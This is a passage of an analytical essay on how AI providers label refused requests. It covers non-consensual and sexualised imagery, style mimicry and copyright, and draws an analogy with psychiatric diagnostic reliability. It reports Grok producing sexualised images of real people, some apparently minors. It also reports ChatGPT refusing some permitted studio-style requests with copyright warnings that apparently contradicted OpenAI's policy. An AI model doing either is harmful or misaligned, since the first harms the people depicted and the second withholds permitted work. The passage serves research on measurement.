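After the new restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, according to Conger and colleagues. CCDH could have counted some of those pictures, because its definition includes swimwear. They wouldn't appear in any count of refusals, because Grok didn't refuse to make them.

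### How many children

The figures for children differ even more. About 2% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images, or roughly 400, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its own sample of 20,000.

CCDH extrapolated its 101 images to a total of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Scaling Bouchaud's figures to the same total would give about 92,000 images of young people, or about 7,000 of young women and girls in minimal attire. These are not good estimates, because the two samples overlap by only four days, but a careless headline could call any of the three totals "images of minors". (Companies'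 reports to the US child-protection system marked "Generative AI" are a separate series.)

Even the age limit was inconsistent. Bouchaud counted people who appeared to be "18 years old or younger", which includes some adults. The later AI Forensics brief reports the same 2% as people "appearing under 18". The difference matters because the women in the sample had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many were probably close to the limit. A model that underestimated ages by a few years could classify many adults as minors.

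### Four requests at the border

The neighbouring categories often differ from non-consensual imagery by a single fact, which the annotator may not have.

| Refused request | Missing fact | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| An adult asks for a nude edit of a photograph "of me" | Whether the user is the person in it | Adult sexual content, or non-consensual imagery |
| An erotic picture of an invented elf queen who resembles a film star | Whether viewers would recognise the star | Adult sexual content, deepfake, or non-consensual imagery |
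| A swimwear edit of a stranger who could be 17 or 19 | The person's age | Sexualised minors, or non-consensual imagery |
| A president in a bunny costume | Whether the picture is sexual or just a joke | Deepfake, or non-consensual imagery |

If the adult is telling the truth, the edit is adult sexual content. The Take It Down Act has an exception for people who publish such images of themselves. But a provider that can't verify the claim might label every nude edit of a real photograph as non-consensual, to be safe. Another provider might believe its users and report far fewer. If that second provider used Kamimura's draft list, it would presumably have to file these requests under OTHER.

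The label for the elf queen depends largely on whether the user names the film star. If the prompt only describes a face, the resemblance would have appeared in the picture, which was never made. Even with a picture, an annotator who had never seen the star's films might miss it. The legal definitions don't settle the label either, because both the American law and the EU ban depend on whether the person is identifiable, and a vague resemblance may or may not be enough to identify someone.

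The label for the swimwear edit depends on the age of the person pictured, even when the request is the same. Under single-label coding, a provider that treats people of uncertain age as minors will report more cases of sexualised minors and fewer of non-consensual imagery than one that treats them as adults. With multi-label coding, both providers could label the edit as non-consensual, but they would still disagree about whether to add the label for minors.

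The conversations that Fontana and colleagues classify as intimate include a real request to put Donald Trump in a revealing bunny costume, and Trump was the target in 20 of them. Many people would call the costume request satire, and the EU ban probably wouldn't cover a costume that hides the intimate parts.

Providers may agree that a request is unacceptable without agreeing on the reason. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes how WIRED tested other chatbots with prompts similar to those behind a set of videos on Grok, which showed a giant man holding partly clothed celebrities captive. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, while Gemini refused one request and fulfilled another. Annotators could reasonably classify the first three chatbots' refusals as non-consensual imagery, deepfakes or violence.

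### Agreement on consent, identity and age

Fontana and colleagues give the most useful reliability figures. Three of the authors independently labelled 200 conversations. Fleiss' kappa was 0.725 for whether the user had requested an intimate image of a real person and 0.736 for whether Grok had complied. Both values are well above the 0.50 that Tonneau and colleagues found for labelling tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral.

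The score is high partly because of the sample. A language model had flagged half of the 200 conversations as intimate, compared with about 5% of all the conversations it analysed. Kappa would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where the category is rare. The annotators also had Grok's finished pictures, which annotators of refusals usually won't have, and they still disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and the edit showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate.

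The model was good at finding cases but flagged too many. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 (58%) of the 2,643 conversations that it marked as both requested and fulfilled. Without this review, the published share would have been 5.3% instead of 3.05%, a far bigger change than the one from excluding first-person requests. Only one person did the review, because the researchers wanted to limit exposure to disturbing material, so another reviewer might have confirmed a different number.

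There is no agreement figure for consent because only one annotator sorted the requests into first-person and third-person. A second annotator would probably have agreed on most of them, but this would show only that people read pronouns the same way.

On identity, the results depend heavily on the question. Two annotators judged who the targets were:

| Question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Perceived gender presentation | 0.913 |
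| Number of people targeted | 0.661 |
| Whether the model had named the person correctly | 0.530 |
| Public role, such as celebrity or private individual | 0.441 |

The low kappa for names is partly due to the prevalence problem, since the annotators agreed on 90.6% of names and most of the names were right. The result for public role is more worrying because annotators often confused private individuals with people who make online content, including adult content. A provider with a separate category for celebrities would therefore have trouble applying it consistently.

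None of these questions quite measures whether a person can be identified. A private person may be unknown to every annotator but instantly recognisable to classmates or colleagues. If annotators count only people they can name, they will miss many victims who aren't famous.

These studies don't report how well people agree on apparent age. Bouchaud confirmed the shares for attire and gender by examining 100 images by hand. If those images were drawn at random, only about two would have shown someone who looked 18 or younger, too few to test the model's judgement of age.

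When a request has no photograph, the annotator has to infer age from words. Rankin reports that Virginia's lawsuit alleges Grok's published instructions said "teenage" or "girl" doesn't necessarily imply someone underage. That is true, since some teenagers are 18 or 19, but a provider that follows this rule will label fewer requests as sexualising minors than one that treats "teenage" as a warning sign.

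There seem to be no figures on how reliably annotators judge consent, identifiability or apparent age in refused requests. Collecting them would require several people to examine the same prompts and uploaded photographs, some of which would be distressing. Even researchers who study the problem try not to view suspected child abuse material, and CCDH took steps to avoid it.

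## Style mimicry: a category without an agreed boundary

Style mimicry means producing new work in the recognisable manner of a particular artist without copying any single work. An annotator can know everything about such a request and still have no agreed rule for labelling it. By contrast, an annotator who can't label an intimate picture often lacks a fact, such as the age of the person in it.

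Imitating an artist with AI used to take some effort. *Glaze* (2023), a paper about software that protects artists' pictures from imitation, mimicked each artist by training an image generator further on that artist's work. For artists in one large collection, it used 24 pictures each. Two years later, OpenAI wrote that its image model could imitate some artists when a user put the artist's name in the prompt.

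### What copyright protects

US copyright protects a particular work, such as one painting, but not the ideas or methods behind it. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even if a protected work contains it. A painter who invents a new way of painting clouds therefore owns the copyright in the paintings but can't stop others from painting clouds that way.

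A picture in somebody's style can still infringe copyright if it also copies protected material, such as a character or a distinctive composition. The copy doesn't have to be exact, so courts must decide whether the two works are "substantially similar". This legal boundary is also fuzzy, but it's separate from the boundary of a style.

The US Copyright Office considered whether artists need more protection in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024), a report on digital replicas (realistic AI imitations of a person). "Many comments" had asked for protection against imitation of an artist's style, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. The Office acknowledged these concerns and pointed to some existing legal remedies, but didn't recommend covering style in a new federal law on replicas, according to a Library of Congress post (2024).

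The US Copyright Office addressed style again in its May 2025 report on AI training. Companies that train on copyrighted works usually rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. According to The Decoder's *US Copyright Office says fair use does not cover AI trained on*, the Office thinks it weighs against this defence if a model's output resembles human work in style, function or expression and competes with the originals. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025) calls this competition market dilution. A model's ability to imitate styles could therefore count against the company in a lawsuit about training, even if no single imitation infringes copyright.

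In court, companies still rely on the distinction between a work and its style. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports on a case about roughly 104,000 licensed car photographs. In motions filed on 12 October 2026, the three companies argued, among other things, that the outputs copy only a photographic "look". This is the defendants' argument, not a ruling.

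### What providers' rules cover

OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists goes back at least to its DALL-E 3 image generator in 2023, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. When the company released a new image generator in March 2025, it again "added a refusal which triggers when a user attempts" to get an image in a living artist's style. OpenAI called this a conservative approach for that version while it learned how creative people used the tool.

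Users soon posted many pictures on social media in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then said that it still blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles".

It isn't clear whether the living-artist rule still applies. OpenAI's *System Card* for Images 2.0 (April 2026) doesn't mention artists' styles. Neither does the September card for Images 2.5, and its test results have no row for style or copyright. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, contains only a general ban on using other people's intellectual property in ways that violate their rights. None of these documents repeats or withdraws the rule.

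Adobe has a much broader rule for pictures submitted to its stock marketplace. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated in September 2026, bars the names of artists, characters and creative works from prompts, along with phrases such as "in the style of" and "inspired by".

| What the prompt refers to | OpenAI's statements, 2025 | Adobe's marketplace, 2026 |
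|---|---|---|
| A named living artist | Refused | Barred |
| A named dead artist | Not covered by the refusal | Barred |
| A studio | Permitted | Barred with "in the style of" or the title of a work |
| A fictional character | Barred if the use violates someone's rights | Barred |
| A described style, with no names | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Unlike OpenAI's rule, Adobe's governs what people can sell, so a generator may make a picture that Adobe then rejects. But a provider that used Adobe's list to decide what to refuse would record far more style refusals than one that used OpenAI's.

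OpenAI's rule also depends on whether the painter is alive. It stops covering requests for a painter's style when the painter dies, even though the heirs may still own the copyright in every painting. Van Gogh is an easy case. In *Unpacking the US Copyright Office's Third Report on Generative AI*, Groothaert asked DALL-E 3 for a view of the sea in Van Gogh's style and got one within seconds.

### Looking for a name

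The simplest way to detect style mimicry is to search the prompt for an artist's name. This requires a list of artists and, if the rule covers only living ones, a record of who is alive. The search could also require a phrase such as "in the style of" near the name.

Two annotators with the same list should agree almost perfectly on whether a listed name appears, although there seems to be no published figure for this. Their labels may still be wrong about style mimicry. A curator who wants a poster for a Yayoi Kusama exhibition has to name Kusama, but may want a plain design that doesn't imitate her style. A user can also upload an illustrator's drawing and ask for "another one like this" without naming anybody.

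A provider that lists 500 famous painters will miss a little-known illustrator, who may have more to lose from imitation. Letting a language model decide which names belong to artists will probably catch more artists but may be less predictable.

Even requests that use a famous name can get inconsistent results. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* describes a test in which ChatGPT responded to some requests for Ghibli-style images with a copyright warning and to others with the picture. The Decoder suggests that the language model may have produced the warnings on its own, not because of a deliberate restriction. If so, some of these refusals contradicted the provider's policy, but a count of style refusals would still include them.

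### Asking a person

A person can instead look at the picture and judge whether it imitates the artist. This catches imitations whose prompts don't name the artist, and allows the Kusama poster if it looks nothing like Kusama's work. But when a system refuses the prompt, there is no picture to judge.

The most relevant evidence on how well people agree concerns broad historical styles. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026), six art historians named the style of 50 works, ten from each of five styles, including Baroque and Romanticism. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. If they used the five labels about equally often, two historians agreed on roughly 62% of the works on average.

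That is quite low for experts, but the researchers had chosen styles that share visual features, and the historians noted that Romanticism and Realism overlap in the collection. On the other hand, all six historians belonged to the research team and saw a model's guess at each work's style, which may have nudged them towards the same answer. Their average kappa with the collection's own labels was 0.55.

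Annotators might recognise a few unmistakable artists more reliably than they recognise a period, but an ordinary annotator won't know most working illustrators. To judge whether a picture imitates one of them, the annotator would need examples of the illustrator's work, and somebody would have to choose them. There seems to be no study of how consistently people judge whether a generated picture imitates a particular living artist, which is what a provider would need to know.

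People may also disagree about which features to compare. Limpijankit and colleagues found that a model relied on subject matter more than the historians did, for example by linking trees and forests to Romanticism. An annotator could make the same mistake and label every picture of a spotted pumpkin as an imitation of Kusama.

### Computing a score

Software can also score how similar pictures are. The usual tool is the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), a model trained on about half a million pictures tagged with artists, media and movements. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CSD, calls style "a subjective property of an image".

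CSD turns each picture into a list of 768 numbers. The software computes the cosine between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. To score a generated picture, researchers usually average its cosines with a set of reference works by the artist. Somepalli and colleagues supposed that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 means it is present. A provider would still have to decide how to label pictures that score in between.

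The same picture always gets the same score, so reliability is perfect if everyone uses the same model, references and threshold. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tested whether the score is also valid as evidence of one artist's style. If it is, an artist's works should be more similar to each other than to anybody else's. Let w be the median cosine between pairs of works by one artist. Compute the median cosine between these works and the works of each other artist in turn, and let c be the largest of the results. The "discrimination gap" is

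g = w − c

and a negative gap means that another artist's works are typically closer to the artist's works than those are to one another.

For the Japanese painter Kawanabe Kyōsai, w is 0.449. The closest other artist is Tōshūsai Sharaku, with c = 0.534, so the gap is −0.085. A high score for a picture "in the style of Kyōsai" therefore doesn't show that it imitates Kyōsai in particular.

The gap was negative for 20 of the 89 artists whose works Frochte collected and checked. Only three of those 20 gaps were clearly below zero, so the results for individual artists are very uncertain, but the overall rate was fairly stable. In a larger collection, the gap was negative for 646 of 1,639 artists. Each additional artist is another possible rival, so adding names can turn a positive gap negative but never the reverse. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that the larger collection was harder.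 A provider that protects more artists by adding them to its reference list should expect to confuse more of them.

Frochte also tested images from four generators. The score ranked the intended artist first for 88 of 95 images when the artist had a positive gap, but for only 1 of 92 when the gap was negative. The difference is large, but it comes from only eight artists, four in each group.

Frochte made artists slightly easier to tell apart by correcting for those whose works resemble nearly everything and by using larger images. The probability that two works by the same artist score as more similar than two works by different artists rose from 0.891 to 0.911. But the overlap between artists of the same tradition remained with all four models tested.

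Frochte points out that a negative gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because two painters of the same school may produce similar work. This is a problem for a refusal category that covers only one of them. If a living illustrator works in the manner of a dead one, the score may not distinguish an imitation that OpenAI's rule forbids from one that it allows. Frochte's collection contains only public-domain works, so it can't show how often this happens with living illustrators.

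Some tools go further and treat a style comparison as legal advice. *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) presents ArtBulb, which compares a user's AI-generated works with those of 851 human artists and 104 AI artists. A sample report rates the possibility of copyright infringement as low, although it describes six works by human artists as "quite similar". The report sensibly mentions composition as well as colour, but comparing styles can't settle whether particular works were copied.

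### One wish in three wordings

A user who wants a family photo to look like a frame from a Studio Ghibli film could ask for the style of Studio Ghibli or of Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio. The user could instead ask for hand-painted backgrounds, soft colours, towering summer clouds and simple, round faces. The University of Sydney (2025) notes that using the studio's name saves users from describing every aspect of the image. All three prompts could produce nearly the same picture.

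| Wording | OpenAI's 2025 rule | Adobe's list, used as a refusal rule | Judging only the finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the style of Hayao Miyazaki" | Style mimicry | Style mimicry | Same label for all three |
| "in the style of Studio Ghibli" | Allowed | Style mimicry | Same label for all three |
| Description without names | Allowed | Allowed | Same label for all three |

Suppose 1,000 users want this picture, and 300 name Miyazaki, 500 name the studio and 200 describe the style. OpenAI's rule would produce 300 refusals and Adobe's list 800. Review based only on the finished pictures, whether by a person or a score, might flag all of them or none, depending on the threshold.

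The refusal message can also change the label. When ChatGPT refused some Ghibli requests with a warning about copyright, an annotator coding the stated reason would have chosen a copyright category, while one coding the request would have chosen style mimicry. Kamimura's draft format for refusal records has separate values for the two, but both names include "copyright". The copyright label becomes much easier to defend if the user also asks for Totoro, one of the studio's characters, to stand next to the children.

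### A harm or a policy choice

Artists have good reasons to object to these pictures. Someone who types an illustrator's name into a generator might otherwise have hired the illustrator or bought a print. The prompt also works because of the illustrator's reputation. Human imitators have always existed, but they need time to learn a style and more time to make each picture, whereas the Copyright Office describes AI as producing content at "superhuman speed and scale".

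Many artists also object to the training. A footnote in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* quotes the artist Karla Ortiz, who found that companies had taken nearly all of her work "without our consent, credit or compensation". Refusing requests that name Ortiz wouldn't undo that. During the Ghibli trend, 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'* recalled Miyazaki's description of AI as "an insult to life itself", but he said this in a 2016 documentary and wasn't talking about the imitation of his style.

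The case for allowing imitation is that art depends on it. Students copy their teachers, and artists in a tradition work in similar ways. In Frochte's data, the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan's works are slightly closer to Ivan Shishkin's than to one another. If Shishkin could have owned his style, Levitan might have needed permission to use it. A ban on imitation would also hinder parody, teaching and fan art, most of which doesn't replace a commission.

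I think both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different things. The artists' best argument is about how the total volume of imitations affects their income. The case for free imitation is strongest for a single picture, which is what a refusal concerns. The annotator can't tell from the prompt whether anyone lost a commission, and the law generally doesn't give artists control over their style. A style refusal is therefore better evidence of a provider's policy than of a harm. A company may still reasonably decide to protect artists more than the law does.

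### Comparing a provider that refuses with one that allows

Suppose providers A and B each receive 10,000 requests for work in the style of a named living artist and 1,000 hateful requests. Both refuse all the hateful requests, but only A refuses the style requests. A then reports 11,000 refusals, about 9% of them for hate, and B reports 1,000, all for hate. Although both companies received the same requests, a reader might conclude from these figures that A's users misbehave more, or that B has a serious problem with hate.

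The hate counts are still comparable if both companies label hate the same way. The totals and percentages are comparable only if someone first removes the style refusals from A's figures. B should list style as "allowed" rather than zero, because readers could take a zero to mean that nobody asked. If B also counted the requests it fulfilled that named a living artist, readers could at least compare demand.

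If two providers both refuse style requests, their refusal counts are comparable only if they apply the same rule to dead artists and studios, and preferably use the same list of names. Even then, the counts may diverge as users learn which requests succeed. A user whose request for Miyazaki's style is refused can ask for Studio Ghibli's a few seconds later, so the provider may log one refusal and one success for someone who got the picture they wanted.

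## Do written criteria produce agreement? The evidence from psychiatric diagnosis

Annotators disagree about hate and style mimicry partly because the definitions are short or missing. A provider could write out exactly what a request must contain to get each label. American psychiatrists tried this for diagnoses in 1980, and researchers have since measured how well it worked. Psychiatrists' task is similar to annotators' because they sort people into categories mainly by what those people say and do, with no blood test or scan to settle most diagnoses.

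### New York and London

According to *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, the rate of first hospital admissions for schizophrenia around 1960 was about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales. For manic-depressive psychosis, the rate was nine times as high in England and Wales as in the United States. These differences might have been real, which would have made them a valuable clue to the causes of both illnesses, or doctors in the two countries might have been giving different names to the same condition.

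The US-UK Diagnostic Project, whose main report Cooper and colleagues published in 1972, examined whether American and British hospitals reported different rates of diagnoses because their patients differed or because their doctors used diagnostic terms differently. In an early comparison from 1969, project staff diagnosed consecutive admissions to one American state hospital and one English hospital, independently of the hospitals' own doctors. The frequencies of the project's diagnoses differed less between the two hospitals than those of the official diagnoses, so part of the gap came from how doctors used the terms. Cooper and colleagues concluded that some of the gap was real, because the two groups of patients also differed clinically.

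Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1970), in *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders*, sampled patients from public mental hospitals in New York and London. They found that the difference in diagnoses came mainly from how hospital staff diagnosed patients. Leaving aside addiction and organic disorders, New York staff tended to diagnose schizophrenia in all kinds of patients, whereas London staff divided them between schizophrenia and affective (mood) disorders.

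The same method would work for refusals. Suppose provider A labels 300 of 1,000 refusals as hate and provider B labels 150 of 1,000. One outside team then relabels both samples with a single codebook and finds 210 and 180. The gap shrinks from 150 refusals to 30, so about 120 of the original difference came from labelling. The comparison is still informative if the team makes some mistakes, provided it makes the same kinds at the same rate on both samples.

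The project's researchers also removed differences between patients by showing large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries the same filmed interviews with eight patients (Kendell et al., 1971). The audiences disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The American concept of schizophrenia was much broader than the British one and included part of what British psychiatrists called depression, as well as substantial parts of mania, neurotic illness and personality disorder.

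Doctors may also use a broad category more often because the mix of patients changes. Kuriansky and Gurland (1974) suggest that clear cases of schizophrenia became rarer and ambiguous ones more common, which gave doctors with a broad concept of the disorder more chances to diagnose it. A provider could likewise count more requests as hate if its users' requests became more ambiguous.

### What DSM-III changed

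American hospitals each once used their own diagnostic system, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) gave them shared names for disorders, but its first two editions offered little guidance on which patients qualified for each diagnosis. *How "mood‐incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III* quotes a description of their entries as brief and usually without operational criteria, so a psychiatrist trying to tell schizophrenia from mania would find little help in them. Kamimura's draft list of refusal categories is at about this stage.

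The third edition, DSM-III, appeared in 1980 with explicit criteria. An entry now listed the symptoms that count, how many a patient must have, how long they must last and which other conditions rule the diagnosis out. Many of these lists are polythetic, meaning a patient has to meet a certain number of the criteria but not any particular set.

In the current manual, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. There are 227 combinations of symptoms that qualify, and two patients with the diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. The rule is precise, but it doesn't describe a single, easily recognised condition, and a clinician still has to decide whether each symptom is present.

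The DSM-III field trials seemed to show a large improvement in reliability. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) compares the kappas from these trials with earlier and later ones. The earlier figures come from a 1974 re-analysis by the statistician Joseph Fleiss and Robert Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III.

| Diagnosis | 1974 re-analysis | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
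|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Affective disorders | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 for bipolar I, 0.28 for major depression |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder |

Spitzer and Fleiss concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good". Nearly forty years later, after three decades of explicit criteria, the kappa for schizophrenia was lower than the one they had reported.

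### The DSM-5 field trials

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) tested the DSM-5 criteria at eleven academic centres, seven for adults and four for children. The centres enrolled consecutive patients, including those with several disorders or an unclear presentation. Two randomly assigned clinicians, who didn't know the patient's earlier diagnoses, interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. They interviewed as they normally would, then went through the criteria on a computerised checklist.

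The trials gave usable kappas for 23 diagnoses. The highest was 0.78, for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia. Autism spectrum disorder reached 0.69, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) 0.67 and alcohol use disorder 0.40.

The researchers used a version of kappa that pools the clinicians' rates, and it translates neatly into probabilities. Let P be the share of patients who get a diagnosis. If the first clinician makes the diagnosis, the probability that the second does too is

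κ + P(1 − κ)

and if the first clinician doesn't, it is

P(1 − κ)

Kappa is the difference between the chance that a patient gets a diagnosis from one clinician if the other gave it and the chance if the other did not. At the Houston centre, 42% of patients had PTSD and kappa was 0.69, so a patient whom one clinician diagnosed with PTSD had an 82% chance of getting that diagnosis from the other, compared with 13% for everyone else. For major depression, the prevalence was 36% and kappa was 0.25, so the chances were 52% and 27%. One clinician's diagnosis of depression was therefore a rather weak predictor of the other's.

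Regier and colleagues point to comorbidity, or having several disorders at once, to explain why clinicians agreed so poorly on a diagnosis as familiar as depression. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, they agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three. A journal editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, adds that the criteria for depression cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment.

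The results also varied a great deal between centres that used the same criteria:

| Diagnosis | Highest kappa | Lowest kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.73 (Mayo Clinic) | 0.27 (San Antonio) |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.76 (Mayo Clinic) | 0.18 (UCLA) |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.75 (Toronto) | 0.34 (Houston) |
| Major depression | 0.42 (UCLA) | 0.13 (San Antonio) |

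Bipolar I disorder shows that two centres can report similar totals even when their clinicians differ in how consistently they make the diagnosis. The Mayo Clinic found the disorder in 25% of patients and San Antonio in 28%, but by the formula above, a second clinician would confirm the diagnosis about 80% of the time at the Mayo Clinic and 47% of the time in San Antonio.

Even these kappas measure only agreement between colleagues at the same centre. The trials didn't test whether a clinician from the Mayo Clinic would agree with one from San Antonio about the same patient, which is the comparison that matters most for refusal statistics. The films from the 1970s come closer to testing this.

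### How much agreement is enough?

A year before these results came out, Helena Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 task force published a commentary on what to expect. They thought a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous, 0.6 to 0.8 would be cause for celebration, 0.4 to 0.6 was realistic, and 0.2 to 0.4 was acceptable.

They argued that psychiatry shouldn't have to meet a standard that the rest of medicine fails. When two doctors look at the same X-ray or similar material, kappa is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. Studies in which two doctors examine the same patient separately are rare, and they often find less agreement. Kappa was between 0.36 and 0.60 for anaemia, which doctors can judge by looking at the inside of the eyelid, and between 0.07 and 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

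Spitzer, Williams and Endicott called this a step backward. Researchers had traditionally treated kappas below 0.4 as poor, and the DSM-III team had required more than 0.7 for good agreement. Spitzer and his colleagues pointed out that the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 overall in patients whom two clinicians interviewed separately, so ordinary clinicians could evidently do better than 0.4. They also checked one of the medical comparisons, a study of children's skin infections that reported kappas of about 0.4 and described that agreement as poor.

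*A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (Psychiatric Times, 2012) also criticizes the task force for asking readers to accept what had always been unacceptable. When a proposed diagnosis proves unreliable, one honest response is to admit that the diagnosis was a bad idea or that its wording is too ambiguous to use.

The task force replied that the DSM-III figures were too weak to serve as a standard. Clinicians in those trials could choose which patients to evaluate, although Regier and colleagues describe the sampling as random, and the organisers trusted them to work independently and report every result. Only three diagnoses seemed to have 25 or more cases, and the four with a perfect kappa of 1.00 were each based on three patients or fewer. The task force also quoted a kappa of 0.59 for affective disorders, while Boberg and colleagues list 0.83, so the DSM-III kappa depends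 on which published figure is used.

The reply is convincing about the old trials, since a kappa from three patients is hard to defend, but much less convincing as a defence of low kappas today. The task force said it would accept values between 0.2 and 0.4 for rare disorders, where a little random error can outweigh the signal. But between 19% and 37% of the patients at the adult centres had major depression. The task force's own target was about 0.5 for a diagnosis that half of patients have. The kappa of 0.28 for depression therefore falls short even by the lenient standard, and it was rated "questionable" in the published results.

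The words used to describe levels of agreement have changed along with the standards. The DSM-5 report calls any kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", which includes the 0.46 for schizophrenia. The editorial even says that the problem of distinguishing schizophrenia from neighbouring disorders "has largely resolved". A provider that reports "good agreement" about its hate labels should therefore have to give the number too.

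### How the design of a study changes kappa

Part of the fall between the editions comes from how researchers measured agreement. Agreement is easiest to reach when one clinician judges the same material twice, harder when two clinicians judge the same recording, and harder still when each interviews the patient. Each step adds another source of disagreement, so kappa will normally fall even if the criteria and the clinicians' skill don't change.

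The DSM-IV trials of the 1990s often used recordings, carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians. According to Psychiatric News, earlier trials may also have inflated agreement by leaving out ambiguous cases and comparing people who obviously had a disorder with people who obviously didn't. The criteria for major depression were the same in DSM-IV and DSM-5, so a lower kappa for depression in the later trials can't be due to new wording.

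Chmielewski and colleagues (2015) compared the designs directly, using DSM-IV diagnoses and structured interviews. The average kappa was 0.80 when a second clinician listened to a recording of the first interview, but 0.47 when a second clinician interviewed the patient again. The patients' reports of their symptoms were very stable between the two interviews, so real changes in their condition probably explain little of the drop.

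Clinicians agree more easily when they rate a recorded interview because they all have the same evidence. If the first clinician never asks about hearing voices, the second has no answer to assess. Likewise, two annotators reading the same log entry may agree that a refusal is about sexual content because the entry contains only the text of the prompt. A provider that had also kept the uploaded photograph would see that it shows a real woman. Agreement on a shared log can therefore overstate how well two providers would agree if each kept its own records.

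Giving doctors the same evidence isn't enough to produce high agreement, though. Boberg and colleagues gave written case descriptions to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Diagnosing from these descriptions is probably the closest psychiatric equivalent to labelling stored prompts. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses in the World Health Organization's ICD-10 classification. Even after the researchers merged some related diagnoses, which makes agreement easier, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time.

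Experience made little difference. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for trainees, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Agreement depended more on the case. For one patient, 94% of doctors chose bipolar disorder. For another, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 37% chose schizophrenia, the diagnosis the researchers had intended. In a separate case of plain OCD, 92% of doctors chose the right diagnosis, so they knew what OCD was. In the schizophrenia case, they seem to have noticed the obsessive symptoms and given too little weight to the psychotic ones, much as nudity drew image raters' attention away from stereotypes.

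The alpha of 0.48 depends partly on the researchers' choice of cases. Four of the nine cases were schizophrenia or a related disorder, and on average only 43% of doctors gave these the intended diagnosis, compared with 84% for the other five. With fewer hard cases, alpha would have been higher. The researchers also did not instruct the doctors to work through the ICD-10 criteria one by one. The study is therefore better evidence of how much people agree when written criteria exist than of how much they would agree if they followed the criteria step by step.

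Software that applies fixed criteria gives the same diagnosis whenever it gets the same data, but that diagnosis can differ from a psychiatrist's. Distillations' *Searching for Schizophrenia* (2019) describes a World Health Organization study of schizophrenia in nine countries that began in the late 1960s. At an early meeting, psychiatrists watched a filmed interview, privately wrote down their diagnoses, and were shocked to find that they disagreed. The researchers then adopted a standard evaluation with 360 items and applied it to 1,202 patients. A computer program used fixed rules to turn the symptom data into diagnoses, which matched 63% of the psychiatrists' diagnoses of schizophrenia.

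Two of the psychiatrists in that study gave identical scores on hundreds of items, and their colleagues suspected that they hadn't worked independently.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Even if psychiatrists agreed perfectly, they could be agreeing on a category that doesn't correspond to any real disorder. Until 1973 the DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Two clinicians who asked patients about their sexual orientation would probably have agreed on nearly every diagnosis, but their agreement would not have been evidence that the patients were ill.

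Kirk and Kutchins made this kind of objection in their 1992 history of DSM-III. *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, published on Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, draws on their account of how Spitzer used kappa to demonstrate a reliability crisis and then offered a fix. In their view, the focus on statistics turned the conceptual question of what should count as a mental disorder into a technical one that researchers could answer with a coefficient.

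Defenders of the criteria reasonably answer that if two clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, researchers can't assemble a consistent group of patients in whom to study its causes or treatment. As Kraemer told Psychiatric News, when two clinicians give a patient different diagnoses, "at least one of them has to be wrong". Regier and colleagues also accept that clinicians can agree on a category that doesn't correspond to a single disease. Clinicians can identify fever reliably, for example, but people with fevers don't all have the same disease.

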